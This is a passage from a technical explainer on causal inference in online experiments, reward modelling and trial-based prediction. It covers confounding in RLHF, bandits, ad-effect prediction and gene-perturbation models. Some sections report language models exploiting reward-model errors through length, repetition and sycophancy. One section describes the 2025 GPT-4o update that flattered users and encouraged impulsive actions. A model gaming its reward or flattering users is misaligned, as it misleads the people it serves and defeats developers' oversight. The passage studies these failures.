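Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the surrogate and on the long-term outcome, "signal" is how much the true effects on the surrogate vary between experiments, and "noise" is the sampling variance within one experiment. Suppose clicks have ρ = 0.5 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25, while return visits have ρ = 0.9 and a ratio of 8. Clicks then score 0.45 and return visits 0.30. An experiment 16 times as large has a sixteenth of the noise, so clicks score 0.50 and return visits 0.73. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated these quantities from 307 past tests of a recommendation system. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix used 123 past tests to compare a new surrogate with its old one, then adopted the new one.

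A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Past tests may also be a poor guide to harmful changes, because companies usually end tests of such changes early. The workshop participants concluded that nothing can replace at least a few long experiments.

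### What randomizing costs

Randomizing gives some users worse service. If the chatbot's style B won approval 10 percentage points more often than style A, using A for a tenth of prompts would lose 10 approvals per 1,000 prompts. Developers can reduce the harm by randomizing less at once. For example, swapping one pair of search results does much less harm than shuffling the whole page. When a bad answer could hurt someone, developers can randomize only among answers they would be willing to give anyway, but the data will then contain nothing about the answers they excluded.

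Long experiments are harder to justify. Facebook left a random group of people with weaker clickbait filters for two years and found that clickbait reduced activity in the long run. A shorter test would have exposed them to less clickbait but given the wrong answer.

Kuaishou inserted its random videos without telling users, which kept their reactions natural but meant that nobody could decline. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), participants gave informed consent to receive daily messages encouraging them to exercise, and were paid if they completed at least two weeks. Each day, an app chose one of five ways of producing the message, with equal probability. Asking for consent seems more important for messages about health than for a short video that people can skip, but it limits who takes part. Of the 93 people who enrolled, only 54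 completed even one daily assessment, and most were young adults at a university.

Rare actions also produce little data. If a system uses a style for one prompt in 1,000, then 100,000 prompts yield only 100 answers in that style, and an approval rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Hofer and colleagues limited their app to four motivational techniques because each additional technique would have required many more participants.

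Finally, users can influence each other. If a randomly chosen group sees a funny video and shares it with friends outside the group, both groups will spend more time on the app, and the comparison will understate the video's effect. On a rental site, steering one group toward cheap apartments leaves fewer for everyone else, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. Randomizing whole cities or circles of friends reduces these problems, but there are far fewer cities than users, so the estimate is less precise. Groups can also affect each other when a model trained on one group's feedback chooses what the other group sees.

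### Learning while choosing

Bandit methods show fewer poor options than purely random choice would, because they use each option less as evidence against it accumulates. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, shows the option that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods choose the option with the highest *plausible* success rate, so they also try options that have little data. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw, so it shows better options more often.

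In one of the Yahoo tests, a UCB method got about 5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy one that picked at random 40% of the time. A version that also used information about each visitor got almost 10% more. However, a bandit doesn't help much if the choice it makes matters little. In the exercise study, users rated messages written by a language model as more helpful than fixed templates, but letting a bandit choose the model's motivational technique made no significant difference.

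Bandits also make the data harder to analyze. Suppose users approve of an option half the time. A program tries it once, drops it if the user disapproves, and otherwise tries it once more. The recorded approval rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. It averages 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the program stops after an initial disapproval, when a second try might have raised the recorded rate.

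Weighting each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the choice that produced it removes this bias, as long as the program records that probability at the time and never lets it fall to zero. UCB methods usually fail this requirement because past data fully determine their next choice. Thompson sampling can give unpopular options very small probabilities, which makes the weights large and the estimates noisy. The usual confidence intervals can also be wrong, because each choice depends on earlier outcomes. Athey, Imbens and Ji cite several methods that restore valid intervals by adjusting the weights as the probabilities change. In a long test, the bandit keeps learning, so the test measures the effect of a changing policy rather than of any one version.

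A company can avoid most of these difficulties by making every choice at random for a small group of users. Yahoo did this in its live tests of three algorithms. It used data from the random group both to train the algorithms and to evaluate them offline, and always showed the other visitors the article with the highest estimated click rate.

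## Does a reward model learn what a response does, or what tends to accompany approval?

A news site can show each of 20 articles to a random group of visitors, but a language model can write too many responses to test them all on users. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would approve of a response. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This adjustment is an intervention because it makes some kinds of response more common. It will raise approval only if the scores reflect the effects of the responses themselves, rather than the circumstances in which people happened to approve of them.

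### From choices to scores

In the standard setup, a person sees a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each response a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

If the two responses score 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% probability that the person picks the first. Training minimizes the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss here is 0.31 if the person picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second. If 73 of every 100 people pick the first response, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. With enough data, the scores therefore reproduce the odds in the recorded choices, whatever produced those choices.

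The predicted probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it. Anything that makes people like both responses more by the same amount, such as an easy question or a generous rater, therefore doesn't affect pairwise choices. Such factors can affect ratings of single responses, and factors that influence which response wins can affect both kinds of data.

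### The prompt and responses as a treatment

The potential-outcomes framework fits this setting if the prompt and the two responses are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. Each person has a potential choice for every combination of prompt and responses. The interventional prediction is the share of people who would pick y₁ if everyone the language model will serve saw a given combination. A reward model trained on logs learns the share who picked y₁ among the people who actually saw that combination.

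The two shares are equal under the same three conditions as in medicine. Consistency can fail if people favor whichever response appears first and the data don't record the order. Confounding arises if the texts a person saw were selected in a way that is related to that person's tastes. The third condition is that every kind of person could be shown every combination of prompt and responses, which no text dataset can meet because almost every prompt and response occurs only once. A reward model has to generalize from features such as accuracy, tone and length, so the data need to contain many combinations of those features. If raters never saw a short, accurate answer, their choices don't show how they would react to one.

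Suppose experts write 90% of the specialist prompts in a dataset, and laypeople write 90% of the everyday prompts. Everyone rates the answers to their own prompts. Experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 80% of the time and laypeople 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. Technical answers then win 75% of the comparisons on specialist prompts and 35% on everyday prompts. The reward model will learn to favor technical answers to specialist prompts, although the type of prompt has no effect on anyone's preference.

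This error is harmless, and even useful, as long as the same people keep asking the same questions, because the developer chooses the response but not the prompt, and the prompt is a clue to who is asking. The error causes harm when the link between people and prompts changes. If patients begin pasting their laboratory results into a chatbot, the reward model will predict that 75% of them prefer a technical answer, when only 30% do.

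More logs of the same kind won't correct this, especially if experts wrote *all* the specialist prompts. The developer could correct it by giving some specialist prompts to randomly chosen laypeople and some everyday prompts to experts, and recording who rated what. The developer could then see that preferences depend on the person and not on the question. This requires less new data than randomizing everything, because it only has to supply the combinations missing from the logs. However, a person rating an answer to someone else's medical question may not react like a patient who needs the answer.

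### Mondays and affordable chalets

Confounding can also come from when people see a text. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies Academia Stack Exchange, a website where academics answer each other's questions and users vote on the answers. Both questions and answers get higher scores when posted on Mondays than on Fridays. Views follow the same weekly pattern, which suggests that the scores reflect traffic more than writing.

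Loghmani built training pairs from answers to the same question, treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, and added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. One model learned simply to imitate the answers. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Both then answered 3,000 new questions in each of 25 runs:

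| Model | Answers containing "Happy" | Answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Imitation | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

A model trained by imitation used the greeting about as often as it occurred in the data, in roughly one answer in seven. DPO made the greeting more common, as if it had caused the votes. Loghmani added the greeting to the data, but the weekly pattern in the scores was already there. Comparing answers to the same question didn't remove this pattern, because people can post those answers on different days.

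Developers can subtract a confounder's influence if they know what the confounder is and have recorded it. Loghmani gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Suppose half the listings are cheap and half are expensive, and guests book the cheap ones on 60% of nights and the expensive ones on 30%, whatever the title says. The word "affordable" appears in 80% of the cheap listings' titles and 10% of the expensive ones'. Guests then book listings with the word on 57% of nights and the others on 35%. A model trained on these rates might use "affordable" in the title for a luxury chalet. Subtracting the average booking rate for each price class before training removes the word's apparent advantage.

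Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, makes this kind of correction to the reward. The evidence for it comes from simulations. The workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than several alternatives, including ODIN, a method designed to keep response length from affecting the reward.

Loghmani also used real experiments to test how useful uncorrected records are. The news site Upworthy had run A/B tests of different headlines for the same story. To imitate a company without experiments, Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each test, along with its click rate. These records contained useful information about which headlines people prefer, but click rates also rose and fell from month to month across the whole site, so a model could partly predict them from topics that were popular at the time. Models trained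 on the records needed a stronger complexity penalty to avoid learning such patterns, and larger models generally needed an even stronger one. Training on the experimental pairs avoided the problem, and the resulting model distinguished winning from losing headlines in new tests with an AUC of 0.82.

### Training on randomly assigned texts

Random assignment removes confounding even from variables that nobody recorded, which a correction like Loghmani's can't do. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* applies random assignment to datasets in which each person reads a text and gives it a number, such as a rating. On the open internet, people who use hate speech are more likely to read it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on those ratings would overestimate how much most readers like it. Crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts to workers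 at random, so many existing datasets are already randomized experiments.

Let P_R(x) be the probability that the experiment showed text x, and P_f(x) the probability that language model f would write it. The average response to f's writing is then estimated by

(1/n) Σ (P_f(xᵢ)/P_R(xᵢ)) × yᵢ

This is the formula for testing a new policy on old logs, applied to whole texts instead of news articles. The method, causal preference optimization (CPO), adjusts the language model to maximize this estimate without a reward model.

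The weights can become extreme because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the adjusted model is 5% more likely than the original source to choose each word of a 100-word text, that text gets a weight of about 130, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.006. A few texts with large weights can therefore determine most of the estimate.

A doubly robust version reduces this noise with a model ĝ that predicts people's responses. It averages ĝ over texts written by a language model, then adds the weighted average of yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ) from the experiment to correct ĝ's errors. Developers can train ĝ on a large set of confounded ratings, because the correction removes the bias this causes on average, as it did in the trials with patients. The noise falls if ĝ predicts better than a constant would and the language model writes many more texts than the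 experiment used. Both versions outperformed the baselines in the paper's tests.

The guarantee requires that the experiment had some chance of showing any text the language model might write, which is hard to satisfy. If the experiment drew from a fixed collection of 1,000 texts, it could not have shown any others, yet a language model almost always writes something new. According to the paper, this is unlikely to matter in practice, because developers usually first train the model on texts of the same kind. In effect, this assumes that people respond similarly to similar texts, which random assignment can't guarantee. Crowd workers may also have different tastes from the people who will use the model.

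Companies can avoid that last problem by experimenting on their own customers. Loghmani cites work by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on A/B tests of email subject lines. The model's subject lines got more clicks than those written by people.

### Users who say nothing

Most users never rate responses, but many copy or share them, which is some evidence that they liked them. A reward model trained to count copied responses as successes and all others as failures would underrate the kinds of responses that users like but rarely copy. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, 5% of the casual replies they like, and nothing they dislike. The copying rates are then 40% and 4%, so the reward model would rate factual answers ten times as highly.

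The remedy is similar to the weighting of rare actions. Dividing each rate by the probability that a satisfied user copies, 0.5 or 0.05, gives 80% for both. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, uses weights of this kind to train reward models on feedback from ordinary use, which requires estimating the probability that a user gives feedback.

Copying poses a further problem because users have no equivalent action to mark a bad answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for data that contain only positive signals. It assumes that a user copies a response when they like it and are also disposed to act. A user who doesn't copy a response could therefore be dissatisfied with it but willing to copy a good one, or could be passive and may or may not have liked it.

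ImplicitRM trains two models at once. One estimates p, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is disposed to act. Given these estimates, the probability that the user liked an uncopied response is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With the true values from the example, this probability is 67% for uncopied factual answers and 79% for uncopied conversational replies. The program uses these probabilities as labels to update both models, then recomputes the probabilities and repeats. If a user rarely copies anything, the fact that they didn't copy a response is then only weak evidence against it.

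However, only the product of p and t can be estimated from the data. A copying rate of 4% could mean that users like 80% of the replies and copy 5% of those, or that they like 5% and copy 80% of those. Swapping p and t leaves every predicted copying rate unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased, but only by assuming that the estimated group probabilities are already correct. Separating liking from copying requires information from outside the logs, such as answers to a direct question put to a random sample of users.

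*CleanRM* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mistaken feedback, such as accidental clicks. The error rates generally can't be determined from the noisy feedback alone, so the method needs a small set of clean labels to calibrate them.

ImplicitRM's tests simulate the missing feedback. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, which in one case came from GPT-4, and hid many of them to imitate users who don't respond. They left the test data intact. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

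| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best alternative method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

They also used the reward models to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, another language model judged 84% of responses safe when silence counted as dislike, 91% with the best alternative and 93% with ImplicitRM.

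Most of the gain thus comes from not making the mistake of treating silence as dislike, which several existing methods also avoid. The simulation was also easier than the problem that motivates ImplicitRM, because the chance that a user acted depended on whether the user liked the response, but not on the kind of prompt. The tests therefore don't show whether the method can tell a poor factual answer from a good conversational reply that nobody copied.

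### Length and other companions of quality

A reward model can learn the wrong reason for people's approval even from a perfectly randomized dataset with a rating for every response. Suppose raters always pick the more accurate of two answers, and in 80% of pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A reward model that only measures length will predict 80% of the choices. Randomizing who reads which answer doesn't help, because the longer answers are still usually the more accurate ones. A language model trained on this reward can then raise its score by adding words, which is much easier than getting more facts right.

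Edited pairs can separate accuracy from length. A developer can edit an accurate answer to make a shorter version with the same content and a version of the same length with a factual error. If the original and the shorter version are labeled a tie, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes their scores together. If the original is labeled better than the flawed version, the loss pushes its score above the flawed one's. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces a similar method called Crome, which uses a language model to judge which attributes of a response matter. Its "causal augmentations" vary those attributes, while its "neutral augmentations" vary attributes that shouldn't matter. The paper reports that this makes reward models more accurate and harder to exploit.

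Another approach is to penalize the reward model for depending on unwanted features, such as length or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty can make the reward model worse when the feature does accompany quality. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are accurate, a good reward model should give long answers higher scores on average, and a penalty that forces both groups to have the same distribution of scores would prevent this.

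*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes another method named CausalRM, which tries to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones inside the model. It improved results on mathematical and dialogue tasks and reduced the exploitation of length and sycophancy. Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. attach explanations such as "avoids collisions" to people's choices between ways of doing a task. The explanations made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions differed from those in training. This approach relies on people knowing and reporting their real reasons.

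These methods all need someone to decide which features ought to matter. Crome uses a language model to decide, but the model's output is not experimental evidence. A developer could instead show the edited versions to randomly chosen users. If users approved equally of the long and short versions, length would have no effect of its own. But if they approved of the long version more often, even though it contained no more information, length would cause approval, and a correct estimate of its effect would be positive. A developer who still wanted the reward model to ignore length would be rejecting approval as the goal rather than correcting a bias.

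### A reward model tested on advertisers

Most of the methods above have been tested with simulated bias or on standard benchmarks. Meta's AdLlama is an exception. Meta trained this model to rewrite advertisers' text, with clicks from Facebook users as the feedback (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

Click rates depend heavily on an ad's picture, product and audience. To remove these influences, the researchers used a feature that lets advertisers submit several texts for an otherwise identical ad. They paired texts from the same ad that each had at least 2,000 views, and labeled the one with the higher click rate as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs. A reward model trained on them ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict each text's click rate separately.

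The two ads differed only in their text, so Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text. The design doesn't fully support that claim, because Meta's system automatically optimizes which version people see. The two texts may therefore have reached different kinds of users, and pairing the ads doesn't remove differences in audience.

The reward model agreed with 57% of the labels on new pairs, which is better than it seems because the labels are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each has 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher measured click rate only about 64% of the time. For such pairs, no model could be expected to agree with more than about 64% of the labels.

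The researchers then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write texts that the reward model scored highly. They penalized length because the language model otherwise tended to write too much. After a certain point, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, which meant the language model was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The researchers decided when to stop training using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments.

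Between February and April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be very small. Without statistical adjustment, the difference in clicks per view was larger, at 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the other model.

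The trial is much better evidence than the reward model's accuracy, because it assigned advertisers to tools at random. But it measures the effect of the whole tool. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving Facebook's delivery system more ads to choose from, and not from better writing. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a clear training signal. The trial can't rule out that AdLlama attracted people who clicked and bought nothing.

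### When approval is the wrong target

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The following week, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

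Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

This failure can be explained without confounding, because flattery may simply cause approval. The people who click on a thumb are probably unusual, and weighting could correct for some of that, but the A/B tests compared randomly chosen users and also favored the update. Suppose a developer writes the same advice with and without praise for the user, shows each user one version at random, and finds that 70% approve of the version with praise and 60% of the version without. The 10-point effect is real, so a reward model that had learned it perfectly would train the language model to flatter users.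 Removing every confounder would only help the reward model estimate that effect more accurately.

Approval is a surrogate for whether a response helps the person, much as a click is a surrogate for whether a reader will come back. It works reasonably well for changes in accuracy, because users who approve of a more accurate answer usually benefit from it. It fails when a response wins approval by agreeing with a bad plan. To learn whether the response helped, one would have to randomize which response users see and measure a later outcome, such as whether they regretted the decisions they made after reading it. After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behavior even when the A/B tests look good.

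## Can a model trained on past experiments predict the effect of a new action?

Organizations can't run a trial of everything they do, but some have already run hundreds of trials. These organizations can use each finished trial as a training example, with a description of the action and its setting as the input and the estimated effect as the label. A model trained on these examples can predict the effects of actions that nobody has tested.

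In the earlier methods, each training example was a person, and nobody could observe the effect on that person. Here each example is a trial, and random assignment makes the estimate of its average effect unbiased. But a trial with a million participants supplies only one label, so even a company that has run a thousand trials has a small dataset.

### Filling in a missing control group

Gordon and colleagues developed a method called Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE), which works this way for advertising. "Incrementality" is the industry's word for the sales that ads cause.

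In the simplest version, the model predicts how many people would have bought the product without the ads. Suppose a platform ran four campaigns as trials, each time withholding the ads from a random control group. The figures are purchases per 1,000 users:

| Campaign | Users who could see the ads | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
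| 4 | 20 | 16.5 | 3.5 |

The best-fitting line through these trials is

control group = 1 + 0.75 × users who could see the ads

A fifth campaign ran without a control group, and 18 of every 1,000 users bought something. The line predicts that a control group would have made 1 + 0.75 × 18 = 14.5 purchases per 1,000 users, so the estimated effect is 3.5 per 1,000.

This calculation requires three assumptions:

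- The campaign would have produced the same figure of 18 if it had been part of a trial. This is usually true, because running a trial changes nothing for the users who can see the ads.
- The tested campaigns are representative of the untested ones. They won't be if advertisers test only the campaigns they have high hopes for. A platform can avoid this problem by choosing which campaigns to test.
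- The relationship between the two groups' purchases stays the same. If people start buying more for reasons unrelated to ads, the old line will credit the ads with some of those purchases.

Even when all three hold, one figure per campaign may not be enough. Without a control group, a campaign that raises purchases from 10 to 14 looks the same as one that raises them from 12 to 14, because both end at 14, so the model needs other information to tell them apart.

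### Why click counts are legitimate predictors

Advertisers often judge a campaign by its last-click conversions. A conversion is a purchase or another outcome the advertiser wants, such as a page view. It counts as "last-click" if the last ad the person clicked before converting, within a window such as seven days, belonged to the campaign. The count includes people who would have bought anyway and misses people who saw the ad, didn't click, and bought later.

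An analyst comparing individual users shouldn't adjust for clicks, because clicking is a consequence of the action, like birthweight in the smoking example. People who click also tend to be more interested in the product to begin with.

PIE can use click data because the trials have already measured the effects. The model only has to learn the usual size of the effect for a given click-based count. In Meta's trials, last-click conversions were about 1.2 times the conversions that the ads caused in e-commerce, 1.5 times in retail and 2.0 times in travel. A count of 600 last-click conversions would therefore suggest that the ads caused about 500 conversions for an online shop, 400 for a retailer and 300 for a travel company. The overcount doesn't distort the predictions if it is similar in tested and untested campaigns.

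Clicks can improve the predictions even if clicking doesn't affect anyone's purchases, because clicks indicate what kinds of people the ads reached. But the relationship Gordon and colleagues found may not hold for ads on search engines. Someone who searches for a product, clicks on an ad for it and buys it probably intended to buy it already, whereas people scrolling through Facebook usually aren't shopping.

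### How accurate are the predictions?

Gordon and colleagues used 998 trials that US advertisers ran on Meta's platforms between November 2019 and March 2020. Each had at least a million users in the group that could see the ads. Most trials measured several outcomes, and counting each pair of trial and outcome separately gave 2,226 examples. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict how many conversions the ads caused per dollar spent.

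The table shows R², the share of variation explained, on examples outside the training data, with more weight on expensive campaigns:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| PIE, campaign and advertiser characteristics only | 0.35 |
| PIE, also using total conversions | 0.46 |
| PIE, also using seven-day last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| PIE, all features | 0.88 |

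Last-click conversions predict a campaign's effect poorly on their own, but they are the most useful addition to the model. They rank campaigns in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.89), and the model learns from the trials how far to scale them down.

Conversions and clicks are available only after a campaign has run, so an advertiser deciding whether to launch one has roughly the information in the second row, where R² is 0.35. PIE is therefore much better at estimating the effect of a finished campaign than at predicting the effect of a planned one.

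Gordon and colleagues also tested whether PIE would lead to the same decisions as a trial. Suppose an advertiser spends $100,000 on a campaign and considers it successful if it causes at least one purchase per $100, or 1,000 in total. If a trial finds 500 purchases but a model predicts 2,000, an advertiser relying on the model would wrongly repeat the campaign. Over a range of thresholds, PIE led to a different decision from the trial for 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click conversions. Last-click conversions mostly erred by making unsuccessful campaigns look successful, while PIE made both kinds of error about equally often. An advertiser who worries only about abandoning good campaigns would therefore gain little by using PIE instead of last-click conversions.

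Amazon's advertising business uses a version of PIE, and Meta independently developed a similar system.

### Predicting the effects of an unseen drug

A new ad campaign resembles thousands of earlier ones, but a new drug may have no close precedent. To predict its effect, a model needs a description of the drug that relates it to other drugs.

Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot causal learning*, propose a method called CaML. "Zero-shot" means that the training data contain nobody who received the new drug. The method has three steps:

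1. For each known drug, take a sample of people who received it and a sample of people who didn't, and use any standard method to give each person a noisy label for the drug's effect.
2. Train one model on all the drugs together. Its inputs are a person's medical history and a description of the drug, such as its position in a database of biomedical relationships, and it minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the label.
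3. Give the model the description of a new drug and a patient's history, and read off the predicted effect.

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested CaML on insurance claims covering tens of millions of patients and on experiments with cells. It predicted the effects of drugs it had not trained on better than strong alternatives that had trained on data from those drugs. Although CaML trained only on single drugs, it also predicted the effects of combinations from the sum of the drugs' descriptions.

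CaML's labels for the claims data come from ordinary records, not trials. Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that none of the known drugs has unmeasured confounders. If doctors give a whole class of drugs to sicker patients for reasons the claims don't record, the model could wrongly learn that the class is harmful and make the same error about a new drug in that class. Testing on other drugs from the same claims might not reveal the error.

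The method also assumes that drugs with similar descriptions have similar effects. If one known drug lowers a risk by 4 points and a closely related one lowers it by 6, the model might predict a 5-point reduction for a new drug whose description lies between them. This prediction would be wrong if the new drug differs in an important way that the description omits.

A later method, FedTransTEE, can use trials instead. Makhija, Kim and Ghosh (2024), in *Leveraging Data from Disparate Sources for ITE Estimation in Federated Learning Settings*, train a shared model across several hospitals without moving patients' data out of them. The hospitals may have tested different treatments and recorded different patient features. For some tests, a language model converts each treatment's description on a trial registry into numbers, which lets the system make predictions for treatments it hasn't seen.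 It did better than existing methods on data from real clinical trials. (Whether a language model can predict a trial's result by itself is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Gene experiments and simple baselines

Cell biology offers a stricter test, because laboratories can run thousands of similar experiments. In each one, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a gene, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. The researchers choose which gene to change, so the data come from interventions. Biologists hope to build a "virtual cell", a model that can predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

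Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with simpler methods. In one test, the models were trained on experiments that activated 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. One simple method predicted the result for each pair by adding the effects of activating each gene alone. For example, if a third gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, but rises to 7 after activating gene A and to 6 after activating gene B, the method predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 after activating both. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this method.

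None of the models were better than a baseline that always predicted no change at finding pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects, a task where a more complex model might have helped.

For single genes absent from the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two baselines. One predicted the average result of the training experiments, whichever gene the researchers had changed. The other was the linear model

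predicted activity = b + gᵀWp

Here b is the measured gene's average activity across the training experiments, g is a short list of numbers describing that gene, p is a similar list for the gene the researchers changed, and W is a table of weights learned from the data. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

The best method was a linear model that used descriptions of the changed genes from CRISPR experiments in a different type of cell. Descriptions from models pretrained on millions of unperturbed cells helped only slightly. This is consistent with the idea that observational data are of little use for predicting the effects of interventions, but the study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

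### Were the models or the scores at fault?

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argues that the usual scores barely distinguish good predictions from useless ones. Suppose changing one gene shifts 50 of 5,000 others by 1 unit each, and measurement noise has a variance of 0.25 per gene. A perfect model would have a total squared error of about 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,250, and a model that predicts no change would have about 1,300, only 4% more. If the score covered only the 50 affected genes, the errors would be 12.5 and 62.5. Across 14 datasets, Miller and colleagues found that deep learning models beat the average and linear baselines on scores that passed their checks, such as scores that weight some genes more heavily.

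Other scores can make models look better than they are. Many genetic changes produce a similar general response in the cell, so a model can score well by predicting that response every time. *Systema* (Viñas Torné et al., 2025) found that predicting the average response did about as well as the leading methods on ten datasets. *AmbiModBench* (2026) therefore measures improvement over that average. A fairly simple regression method predicted the direction of change correctly for 2.3 percentage points more genes than predicting the average response did, a real but small gain.

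The newest results are more favorable to large models. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 564 million cell profiles and 15,905 interventions, including drugs. The model predicts how a response will differ from the average, so it can't score well by repeating what all responses share. In 32 tests, CellGemma captured 49% of the signal achievable given the noise in the data, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar scope.

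Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose new experiments. They screened 15,000 compounds with the model, looking for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests of some compounds that were absent from the model's data, several increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. Such a model can be useful for choosing what to test next even if it misses half the achievable signal, because laboratory tests will reveal its mistakes.

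### How many trials, and how different?

PIE's accuracy depends strongly on the number of trials it is trained on. R² was 0.37 with 50 trials, 0.72 with 400, and 0.81 with 1,600. Few organizations other than large online platforms have run that many comparable trials.

The variety of past experiments also matters. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which teams had to predict the effects of lowering genes' activity in cell types for which they had no such experiments. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the winning team, from the sequencing company Illumina, had its own experimental data on more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers came second by carefully combining 222 public datasets covering 86 kinds of cells and conditions. The top five teams all started from measured results in other cells and adjusted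 them, rather than relying on a model alone.

Those adjustments were too small. When the same gene was targeted in different cell types, the leading models' predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. An adviser to the competition's organizer said the models did not yet add much to measurements from another cell line.

Noise in the labels limits both training and testing. If true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each trial has a standard error of 3 points, even a perfect model would have an R² of 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50. With a standard error of 1 point, its R² would be 0.90. The noise correction described earlier can give a fairer score, but it doesn't improve the labels used for training. PIE's labels were unusually precise because half of its trials had more than 7 million users.

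### How similar is the new action to the old ones?

PIE's R² was 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers in its training data and 0.72 for advertisers it had not seen. Gordon and colleagues then left out whole categories of campaigns. For each category, they compared a model trained on campaigns of the same kind with one trained on an equal number of other campaigns:

| Campaigns to predict | R², trained on the same kind | R², trained on other kinds |
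|---|---|---|
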